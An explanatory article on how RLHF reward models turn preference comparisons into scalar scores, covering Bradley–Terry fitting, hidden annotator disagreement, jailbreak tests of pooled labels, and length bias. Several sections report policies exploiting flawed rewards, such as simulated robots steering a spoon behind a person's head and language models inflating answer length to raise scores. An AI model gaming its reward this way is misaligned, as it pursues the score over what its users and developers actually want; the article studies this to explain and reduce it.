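# Scalar reward models in RLHF: why their scores are hard to inspect and how they absorb bias from preference data

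## How a reward model turns comparisons into one number

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as helpfulness or tact. No one can write a program that checks an answer for tact, but most people can pick the more tactful of two answers. Developers collect many thousands of these choices and train a second model, called the reward model, to predict them. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number (a scalar), with no explanation. That number is the reward used to train the language model, which is usually called the policy.

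The math that links the comparisons to the score fits on a page. It also explains much of the trouble with reward models, including why a score can't be read as a plain measure of quality and how a feature can raise the score merely because it appeared in the preferred answers.

### From choices to scores

OpenAI established the standard procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. A team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine machine-written answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains six preference pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, and a ranking of nine contains 36. OpenAI trained the reward model on these pairs. Finally, the language model answered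 another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to raise the scores.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a looser process at Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two possible replies at each turn and chose the more helpful and honest one, largely by their own idea of what "helpful" meant. The researchers did not expect workers to do much fact-checking, and they report that workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. A preference pair records only which reply won, so a reply chosen for a dead link is recorded in the same way as one chosen for a sound argument.

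The reward model is a language model with a different final layer. In an ordinary language model, the final layer produces a value for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary, and those values are used to choose the next one. Engineers replace that layer with one that has a single output. They keep the rest of the network, including whatever it learned in earlier training.

To get from choices to scores, the field borrowed a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of answer A and r(B) for the score of answer B to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that

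P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Only the gap between the scores appears on the right. A gap of zero gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training then compares this probability with what people chose, through a loss for each pair:

loss = −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected)

Suppose the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The formula gives a 73% chance that the person would make this choice, so the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the person had picked the other answer, the loss would be 1.31. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over all the pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Any feature of the text that helps the network raise the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected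 ones lowers the loss.

The method works within limits. Bai and colleagues found that, for a reward model trained only on helpfulness data, the difference between two answers' scores predicted almost exactly how often people preferred the higher-scoring one. A model trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident, and calibration got worse among high-scoring answers.

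People's choices may not fit the formula, though. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives a counterexample with three answers. With one choice of its parameter, people prefer A to B 52.5% of the time, A to C 52.5% of the time, and B to C 62% of the time. With C's score set to zero, the best-fitting scores are about 0.27 for A and 0.33 for B, because B beats C by a wider margin than A does. The fitted model therefore ranks B above A, even though A wins both of its comparisons. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book, makes the broader complaint that preferences depend on context, drift over time and are "multidimensional, squashed into one number". They also differ between people. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that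 pooling their choices does not recover a neutral human preference.

### What the loss leaves open

Adding 10 to both scores in the example makes them 12.0 and 11.0, but the gap is still 1, so the probability is still 73% and the loss is still 0.31. Both versions fit the data equally well. The shift can also vary by prompt. Because each preference pair contains two answers to the same prompt, a reward model could add 10 to every answer about tax law and subtract 4 from every poem without changing its loss. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt.

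A poem with a score of 3 is therefore not necessarily better than a tax answer with a score of 1. A single score is also not the probability that an answer is right, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) advises a separate calibration step for anyone who needs that probability. Developers set the zero point by convention. For example, OpenAI shifted the scores of InstructGPT's reward model so that answers written by its contractors averaged zero. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues wanted to combine the scores of several reward models, but found that a median or minimum was meaningless if each model had its own zero for each prompt. They added a small term to the loss that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

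Some scores look strange for reasons other than the floating zero. Interconnects' *Why reward models are key for alignment*, a newsletter post from early 2024, reports an off-the-shelf reward model's scores for a sentence that grew by a word or so at a time. "I love to walk" scored −0.385. The unfinished "I love to walk the dog, what do you" scored 2.377, the highest of the twelve fragments, and the finished question scored 1.298. This was one informal trial with one model, and preference data normally consists of whole answers, so training may have done little to constrain the scores of fragments. But nothing in the output explains why adding the seventh word, "what", lowered the score by 1.8 points.

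The loss also doesn't determine which features of an answer should raise its score, and this matters more for bias. Suppose every chosen answer in a dataset is correct and 200 words long, and every rejected answer is wrong and 100 words long. One reward model gives a point for correctness. Another gives a point for every hundred words and ignores the content. Both models score the chosen answer 1 point higher in every pair, which gives a 73% probability that people prefer it and a loss of 0.31. Any weighted average of the two models' scores gives the same result. More pairs of the same kind would not distinguish between the models, but a new prompt could. If the correct answer were 100 words long and the wrong one 200, the first model would give a 73% probability that people prefer the correct answer, and the second would give 27%.

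Length in this example is a spurious feature, meaning a property of an answer that predicts the label in the data without making the answer better. Length is also among the most familiar spurious features in real preference data. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) uses a similar concept of attributes that predict labels without tracking quality. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task and on what people want. A longer answer may be better because it covers more of the topic, in which case the extra length is a by-product of coverage that people value.

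An ordinary accuracy test can miss the problem because the test pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs and contain the same coincidences. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed that a reward model can score well on test pairs even though simulated robots trained on it perform poorly. They trained reward models on 52,326 preference pairs labelled according to a known true reward. In one task, a robot arm had to bring food to a person's mouth. Nearly all the training attempts approached from the front, so the learned reward tracked the signed distance between spoon and mouth, which becomes negative once the spoon passes the mouth, instead of the absolute distance. It picked the better attempt in 97.6% of the test pairs. However, a robot trained on it moved the spoon towards the back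 of the person's head and succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true reward. In an itch-scratching task, test accuracy was 92.8% and the success rate was 1.3%.

In each task, the learned reward gave the bad behaviour a higher score than the good behaviour, so the robots had learned to do what scored well. Because the experimenters knew the true reward, this demonstrates the mechanism very clearly, but it doesn't show how often the same thing happens with text.

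In experiments on language tasks, Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, combining five random seeds for pretraining with five for preference training. The 25 models, which differed only in these seeds, had nearly the same accuracy on held-out pairs. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when choosing the best of 16 new answers, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time, both on the summaries and on a helpfulness task. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports a similar spread among reward models built on Google's Gemma 2B with the same data, and rules out a difference in zero points alone as the cause. Many scoring rules were consistent with the preference pairs, and chance determined which one each model learned.

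### Training a policy against the score

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his RLHF textbook, breaks the final stage into a loop. The policy writes an answer to a prompt and the reward model scores it. A frozen copy of the starting model then works out how likely it would have been to write the same text, and from that comes a penalty for drifting away. The algorithm nudges the policy's weights according to the combined result, and the loop begins again. In symbols, training looks for the policy that maximises

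average score − λ × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities over answers have moved from those of the starting model. The coefficient λ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for this change. Bai and colleagues used a λ of only 0.001 and suspected that they could have dropped the penalty. They also remark that there is "no good reason" to use the score itself as the reward. They followed this custom for simplicity, though they thought punishing bad answers more heavily might work better.

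If training could find the exact optimum, the result would have a simple form, which Rafailov and colleagues derive:

new probability of an answer = starting probability × e^(score/λ) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. If two answers start at 50% each and have scores of 2.0 and 1.0, the higher-scoring answer rises to 73% with λ at 1, 88% with λ at 0.5, and 99.995% with λ at 0.1. Adding a constant to every score for the prompt multiplies every answer's weight by the same factor, which Z cancels, so the scores' arbitrary zero point doesn't affect the probabilities at this stage.

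The reward for a spurious feature such as length does not cancel. The earlier reward model gives a point per hundred words, so it scores a wrong 200-word answer one point above the correct 100-word answer. If the starting policy writes the correct answer 99% of the time and the wrong one 1% of the time, the optimal policy with λ at 0.1 writes the wrong one 99.6% of the time. Real training only approximates this optimum, but it pushes the policy in that direction.

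Reward overoptimisation occurs when a policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure declines. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic early measurement of this effect. It used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained policies against smaller reward models fitted to the gold model's labels. As training continued, the gold score rose and then fell. In their runs, a KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score for a given amount of drift from the initial policy, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

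Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and asked how much the quantity of preference data matters. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, the permitted KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. When data is the limiting factor, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million would raise the gain by only about 40%. Their labels came from the gold model, with at most random noise added. If labels instead systematically favour some feature, a reward model trained on more of them will learn that bias more precisely.

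### Reward models in 2026

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two other sources of reward now used alongside scalar reward models. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check an answer against a known solution. For open-ended tasks, a language model can grade the answer against a written list of criteria, and the grades are then combined into one number. Scalar models are still used where there is no answer key. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that improvement on open-ended prompts required a reward model, while gains from training with a checker levelled off regardless of the prompts used, at least for single replies from models that did not reason at length first. Developers also mix the types. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines a scalar reward model with one that writes out its judgement, and *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) tests checkable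 rewards for open-ended writing against both a scalar model and a language-model grader.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does away with the separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the ideal policy and solves it for the score:

score = λ × ln(policy's probability / starting probability) + a constant for the prompt

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the gap between two scores, so the constant drops out, and the preference pairs can train the policy directly with the same loss. The trained policy then defines an implicit reward. If training doubles the probability of one answer and halves that of another, the implicit reward gap between them is λ × ln 4, or about 1.4λ. Christian, Thompson and colleagues note in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) that under mild conditions the same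 algebra applies to any two language models, so one can read the difference between them as a reward.

DPO fits the same pairs under the same assumption about how people choose, and a spurious correlation in the pairs can mislead it in the same way. According to *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues traced DPO's reliance on spurious features to two properties of the data: how far the chosen answers lean towards the feature on average, and how closely the feature correlates with real quality.

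## One score for people who disagree

Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, combines the helpfulness comparisons described earlier with harmlessness comparisons from a second task. In that task, crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful of two replies, which counted as the rejected one. The first batch contained about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Later batches added 74,000 for helpfulness but only 2,000 for harmlessness.

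Workers could also say how strongly they preferred a reply. The team dropped the pairs with the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight. Anthropic's researchers judged about 320 pairs themselves and agreed with the workers about 63% of the time.

Helpfulness and harmlessness labels often conflict, since a refusal is usually both the safest and the least helpful reply to a dangerous request. Reward models trained on only one set of labels did much worse than chance on the other. Training on a mixture worked better, especially for large models. When Bai and colleagues multiplied the weight on the harmlessness loss by ten, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% for one with 52 billion. They suspected that the mixed models first identified the kind of request and then scored the reply accordingly.

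Balancing helpfulness and harmlessness was harder in the policy. Many early policies told users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. The team concluded that training had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

A reward model trained on the mixture receives the prompt and the replies, but not the instruction that the worker was following. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affected the label but isn't given to the reward model, including the annotator's identity. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its customers. Most of the customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches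 the chatbot to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but it deprives poorer students of information they need to pay for college.

With hidden context, people can choose differently between the same two answers for good reasons, but the reward model has to give each answer one score. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry model then ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others.

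If an answer wins more comparisons than the model predicts, raising its score reduces the loss. At the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins therefore equals its actual number. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the answer with more actual wins must have the higher score.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the result with five people choosing among three colours. To apply the same numbers to three answers, suppose 60% of annotators rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A. The last column below gives the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores, with C fixed at zero.

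| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | 0 |

Most people prefer A to B, but B gets the higher score because people always prefer it to C. The fitted model predicts that people will choose A over B 42% of the time, but 60% do. A policy that starts with equal probabilities for the three answers and is trained to the optimum with λ = 0.1 would write B about 95% of the time. Without C, A would have the higher score, so the ranking of two answers can depend on which other answers annotators compared.

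The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random from a fixed set of answers, and a model that can give each answer any score. Real preference data contains only a few answers to each prompt, and a neural network has to generalise from one prompt to another. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that both constraints obscure the rule in practice. According to *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), a model may be unable to produce the Borda ranking at all if its score has to be a weighted sum of fixed features. The theorem is best read as a description of the ideal result of minimising the loss.

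Siththaranjan and colleagues also found that pooling is harmless when disagreement acts like random noise that affects every answer in the same way, because the reward model then ranks answers by their average value to people. But in general, no method can recover that average from comparisons, because they don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose everyone values answer A at 0. In one population, half value answer B at 3 and half at −1, so B is better on average. In another, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so A is better on average. Both populations split 50–50 between A and B, so their preference data looks identical.

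Much disagreement between annotators does not look like noise. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Annotators clearly disagreed about the winner in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement, allowing more than one per pair. Different tastes in length contributed to 38% of the disagreements sampled from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, while errors in the answers contributed to 14% and 24%. The shares for each cause rest on small samples and the researchers' own judgement, and the full sets of causes they assigned matched only moderately well.

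Zhang and colleagues also found that reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when people disagreed as when they agreed. When most annotators had called a pair a tie, Skywork-Reward, a leading model, still gave the answer it scored higher an average 76% chance of being preferred, compared with 84% when annotators agreed on which answer was better.

### Testing the mixture on jailbreaks

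To test whether hidden context does damage in practice, Siththaranjan and colleagues returned to Anthropic's dataset, which they first had to change. Most of the helpfulness prompts were innocent requests and most of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to cause trouble, so reward models could infer from the prompt which standard applied, much as Bai and colleagues had suspected. They therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the pairs by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 applied the same standard as the original worker, the two agreed 63% of the time.

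They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 into three ordinary reward models, one trained on the helpfulness labels, one on the harmlessness labels and one on both. The main test used 187 jailbreak prompts, which are worded to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each prompt came with one safe reply and one harmful reply from ChatGPT and Claude. The helpfulness model gave the harmful reply the higher score in 52.4% of the pairs, the harmlessness model in 3.7%, and the combined model in 25.1%. On ordinary helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model picked the better reply 72.6% of the time, the combined model 68.2%, and the harmlessness model 49.5%, which is about what random guessing would give.

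This is good evidence that pooling two standards can make a reward model favour harmful replies. It is weaker evidence about the dataset as Anthropic collected it, because the relabelling removed the clues in the prompts. It also does not show that the scores follow the Borda count in particular, since almost any way of blending the labels would put the combined model between the other two. A separate toy problem, in which the researchers knew the true value of every option, tested the theorem more directly. The learned scores there closely followed the Borda count and differed from the average value.

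### Predicting a distribution of scores

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed that a reward model should predict a range of possible scores for each answer. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which together define a bell curve. Another assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. Training still uses preference pairs, but the predicted probability now depends on both distributions. For the bell curves it is

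P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If annotators keep disagreeing about similar answers, the model can fit their choices better by widening the curves.

The method detected the mixture of labels without being given any information about it. The researchers calculated the share of the total variation in scores that came from differences between answers rather than from the spread around each answer. For the bell-curve version, that share was 0.89 with helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 with harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 with both. The ten-score version gave lower figures, ranked in the same order.

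A developer can also penalize answers whose predicted scores are widely spread. The researchers replaced each answer's mean score with its first percentile, the point that only 1% of the predicted scores fall below. On a bell curve, this is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. Suppose a harmful but informative reply has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while a refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful reply has the higher mean, but the refusal has the higher first percentile, about −0.2 compared with −1.5.

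With this rule, the ten-score model preferred the harmful reply in 13.4% of the jailbreak pairs, about half the rate of the ordinary combined model. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. The bell-curve model preferred the harmful reply in 20.3% of the 187 pairs, nine pairs fewer than the ordinary model. When scored by their means alone, both new models did worse than the ordinary one, at 32.1% and 30.5%, so the improvement came from the cautious rule. The researchers tested only the reward models' choices and did not train a chatbot on the cautious scores.

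A wide spread might reflect different instructions to labellers, different groups of people or careless labelling, and the spread alone doesn't show which. It isn't meant to measure how little data the model has seen, because people would still disagree if the data were unlimited. The formula treats the two answers' scores as independent draws, so it can't represent whether the people who dislike A are the same people who like B.

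Even the size of the spread is hard to interpret. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A gap of 1 between means with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.8 gives an 84% preference, and so does a gap of 2 with standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.6. To fix the scale, they add labels for whether each answer clears a low bar and a high bar. If the bars are at 0 and 2, and an answer has an 84% chance of clearing the first and a 16% chance of clearing the second, its mean and standard deviation must both be about 1. The method improved results on four datasets, but the extra labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so their biases could enter the new model too.

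### Does every rule have to trade people off?

A defender of the single score can reply that no rule would satisfy everyone. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a version of this claim in 1951. When there are at least three options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, ranking each pair only by people's views of that pair, and preventing any one person from always deciding the result. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies the theorem to RLHF. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) is more cautious and examines how differences between social choice and RLHF affect such results. For instance, an election ranks only the candidates on the ballot, but a reward model must also score answers that no one has compared.

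The Borda count has merits as a compromise. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that it favours consensus candidates. In the example, B is everyone's first or second choice, while 40% of people rank A last, so B may well be the better answer to give. Majority rule, however, can produce cycles, in which most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. No set of scores can represent a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that, for general preferences, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of annotators grows.

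This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a reward model should follow the majority, but it does little to address the complaint that the trade-off is hidden. Developers who pool labels usually haven't chosen the Borda count deliberately, and they may not know whose preferences prevailed. Anthropic knew which instruction each worker had followed, so it could have trained separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness and decided openly how to combine their scores.

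People can also gain under the Borda count by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall from 0.7 to 0.4 and C's would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. A would then win with 0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues raise this as a weakness of RLHF, though they do not report any annotators doing it. Researchers have since looked for rules under which people gain nothing by lying. One candidate, the main example in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), is to let a randomly chosen person decide.

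### Reward models for several groups

Another approach is to keep several scores. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains a small set of reward models, each with a weight, so that the weighted share of models that score an answer higher in a comparison matches the share of annotators who prefer it. In the three-answer example, one model with a weight of 0.6 and another with 0.4 would match every comparison exactly. A developer can train a separate policy on each reward model, then show users several answers, let them choose a policy, or pick a policy at random according to the weights.

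The procedure adds models to the set one at a time, fitting each mainly to the disagreement that the earlier ones failed to match. In tests on four datasets, two to four models matched the annotators' split on new prompts better than any single model that always picks one answer could. The gains levelled off at around six models. The comparison somewhat favours the set, because a single Bradley–Terry model can also express a 60–40 split as a probability. But that probability comes from a single ranking, and a policy trained to raise the score will still lean towards one side. In one of the datasets, PersonalLLM, the "annotators" were ten sets of machine-generated scores.

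The method doesn't need to know who the annotators are, but it can't identify the groups behind the votes. Suppose half of a population ranks A over B over C and the other half ranks C over B over A. Every pair splits 50–50, as it would if half ranked B over A over C and half ranked C over A over B. But B is no one's first choice in the first population and is the first choice of half the people in the second. Halpern and colleagues therefore aim only to match the votes on pairs, and say that people would have to rank larger sets of answers to show how often each one comes first.

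If the data records which person made each choice, a developer can model individuals. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), a proof of concept, learns a few shared reward functions and a set of weights for each annotator, so that a person's score for an answer is a weighted average of the shared scores. These personal reward models then serve as a pool of potential jurors. Other proposals change the voting rule. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) seeks a policy that reflects groups in proportion to their size, and *Jackpot!* recommends a lottery over answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* says that several such methods make the choice of rule more explicit, but that some of the connections to voting theory are not yet settled practice.

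All of this depends on individual annotators' ratings, which developers have often discarded. HelpSteer2 originally gave only the average of its annotators' ratings, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that a later update added the individual ones. In Anthropic's dataset, according to *Constitutional AI* (2022), a single crowdworker labelled each pair, so there is no split vote for a set of reward models to match.

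## Length: when the longer answer scores higher

Different preferences about length contributed to about two-fifths of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues sampled. Policies also usually write longer answers after RLHF than before. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) present experiments suggesting that the reward model contributes to this increase, which they note earlier researchers had largely dismissed as a side effect of the reinforcement-learning algorithm. A reward model has a length bias if it gives longer answers higher scores even when the extra length doesn't make them better.

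Singhal and colleagues used three datasets. WebGPT contains 19,600 comparisons in which people judged answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical question site Stack Exchange, with the more upvoted answer treated as preferred. RLCD contains 40,000 pairs of chat replies generated automatically, without human judges, using instructions such as a request for unhelpful output to produce the rejected reply. For each dataset, they trained a reward model from Llama-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model that Meta released in 2023. They then trained a policy of the same size against it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF at the time.

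One WebGPT question was why adults don't roll out of bed. Before PPO, the policy answered in one sentence about muscle memory. After PPO, it wrote seven sentences covering safety concerns, medical conditions and medication, and concluded that the reason was mostly choice and comfort. But the longer answer was sometimes better. When asked which of four mixtures a strong magnet would separate, the policy picked paper cups and plastic cups before PPO. After PPO, it picked iron nails and aluminium nails and explained why at length.

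### Scores within bands of equal length

To find out how much of the gain in reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers from before and after PPO into length bands 20 tokens wide (tokens are words or word fragments). They compared the average scores before and after PPO within each band, then averaged the differences, giving more weight to bands with more answers. If PPO had only made the answers longer, the average score within each band would have stayed the same.

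| Dataset | Average tokens before PPO | Average tokens after PPO | Total reward gain | Gain within bands | Share not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

On WebGPT, almost the whole gain came from writing more. But on WebGPT and Stack, answer lengths before and after PPO barely overlapped, so few length bands contained many answers from both before and after training. The researchers repeated the analysis with policies trained under a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept WebGPT answers much closer to their original length. The shares were then 15%, 57% and 19%. Stack's share may be larger partly because its answers were already close to the maximum length before PPO and had little room to grow.

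The bands also can't separate length from other features that vary with it. A 200-token answer may score higher than a 100-token one because it contains more information, but this method would still attribute the difference to length. Separating the two requires comparing different versions of the same answer, which later experiments did for length and several other features.

### A reward for length alone

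Singhal and colleagues then removed the reward model and trained policies on a formula:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

The formula scores an answer only by its length. An answer that hits the target length gets 1, and an answer half as long gets 0.5. The targets were 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD.

On WebGPT, the policy trained for length beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, and the policy trained on the learned reward beat it in 58%. The corresponding figures were 59% and 58% on Stack, and 64% and 63% on RLCD.

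The researchers judged these comparisons with AlpacaFarm, which simulates human annotators by asking OpenAI's language models to choose between two answers. They warn that these simulated annotators may favour length themselves. To check, they sampled eight answers from the starting model and submitted the longest. This won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though the answers were longer on average than those of the policies trained for length. It won 57% on Stack.

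So the judges weren't simply picking the longer answer, at least on WebGPT and RLCD, and training for length must have improved the answers in some other way. Singhal and colleagues suspect the KL penalty was responsible. Repetitive padding is unlikely under the starting model, so the penalty discourages it, and the policy has to reach the target length by adding description. In line with this, policies trained for length without a KL penalty wrote longer answers but won only 53% of comparisons on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

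A formula that ignores quality can produce the same improvement in win rate, so a better win rate is poor evidence that a reward model has learned to recognise quality. The experiment doesn't prove, however, that the learned reward models measured only length.

### A small skew and a strong correlation

The labels favoured length only slightly, with the longer answer winning 55.7% of the pairs in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. But when the researchers sampled eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlations between score and length were 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, where 1 means that the score rises in a straight line with length. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) also found a strong correlation across 4,000 answers, in a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset.

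The percentages show how often the longer answer was the one labelled better, while a correlation shows how closely the score follows length, however small the effect of each extra token. A reward model that learned only a tiny bonus per token would have a correlation of 1. The high correlations therefore suggest that the reward models learned relatively little besides length that distinguished one answer from another.

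To find the reason, Singhal and colleagues trained each reward model for five passes through the data and recorded the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers in every pair, leaving out the first pass because it was noisy. For most pairs, the average gap stayed close to zero, meaning that the model had barely learned which answer people preferred. In the minority of pairs with large gaps, the model had usually given the higher score to the longer answer, whether or not people had chosen it.

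Their explanation is that length is easy to learn, while most signs of quality are hard to learn. Learning to spot a mistake in an answer about magnets doesn't help a model judge an answer about sleep, but length is the same simple clue in every pair with unequal lengths. A larger model didn't help much, as reward models built on Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters were only slightly more accurate than those with 7 billion.

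The direction of the bias depends on the data. In harmlessness data, a short refusal is often the safest reply. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model only on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, the correlation between score and length was about −0.3, and a policy trained against that model did not write longer answers.

### How the policy amplifies a slight preference

The formulas from the first section show what a small skew in the labels could do to a policy. Imagine a reward model that considers only which answer is longer and reproduces the WebGPT preference exactly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 55.7% preference corresponds to a score gap of

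ln(0.557 / 0.443) = 0.23

At the optimum, the policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/λ). Singhal and colleagues used a λ of 0.04. If the starting model is equally likely to write either of two answers, the odds in favour of the longer one become

e^(0.23 / 0.04) ≈ 300 to 1

The labels favoured the longer answer in 55.7% of pairs, but the optimal policy would write it 99.7% of the time. If λ, the weight on the KL penalty, were 1, the policy would write the longer answer 55.7% of the time, matching the labels. At 0.12, the value used in the runs with the stronger KL penalty, it would do so about 87% of the time.

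Real training stops well short of this optimum. Singhal and colleagues ran PPO for 150 to 200 steps and capped answer length. A real reward model also responds to other features, and a quality difference worth more than 0.23 points would reverse the result if the model had learned to score it.

### Balancing the data and adding mismatched answers

Changes to PPO itself helped only a little. Tripling λ cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 120, but the RLCD answers stayed about as long as before. Subtracting a penalty for length, or leaving long answers out of training, often stopped the policy from improving its reward at all. In every run that succeeded, the answers were still longer than the starting model's.

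Singhal and colleagues had more effect when they changed the reward model's data. They balanced a dataset by grouping pairs by difference in length, in steps of 10 tokens, and discarding pairs until the longer answer won as often as it lost in each group. They also tried random pairing, which added 25% to the data by making new pairs from existing answers. Each new pair labels an answer that people had rejected as better than an answer to some other prompt. An answer to the wrong prompt should lose whatever its length, so these pairs reward relevance.

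| Reward model | WebGPT accuracy | WebGPT correlation | Stack accuracy | Stack correlation | RLCD accuracy | RLCD correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.5% | 0.72 | 70.0% | 0.55 | 80.0% | 0.67 |
| Balanced data | 52.6% | −0.13 | 61.9% | −0.09 | 73.1% | 0.62 |
| Random pairing | 62.5% | 0.35 | 72.6% | 0.37 | 80.0% | 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation on WebGPT, but accuracy fell almost to the 50% expected from guessing, so this reward model seems to have learned little besides length. On RLCD the correlation hardly changed, even though length no longer predicted the label. Perhaps the features that this model scored highly, such as extra detail, also made replies longer. The researchers did not determine the cause, but they concluded that skewed labels are not the whole explanation.

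The best result was on Stack, where a policy trained on the balanced reward model wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, fewer than the starting model's 203, and beat the ordinary PPO policy in 57% of simulated comparisons. A reward model can therefore learn enough besides length to improve a policy, at least when the data contains other clear signals. On RLCD, the policy from balanced data won only 44% of comparisons against the ordinary one.

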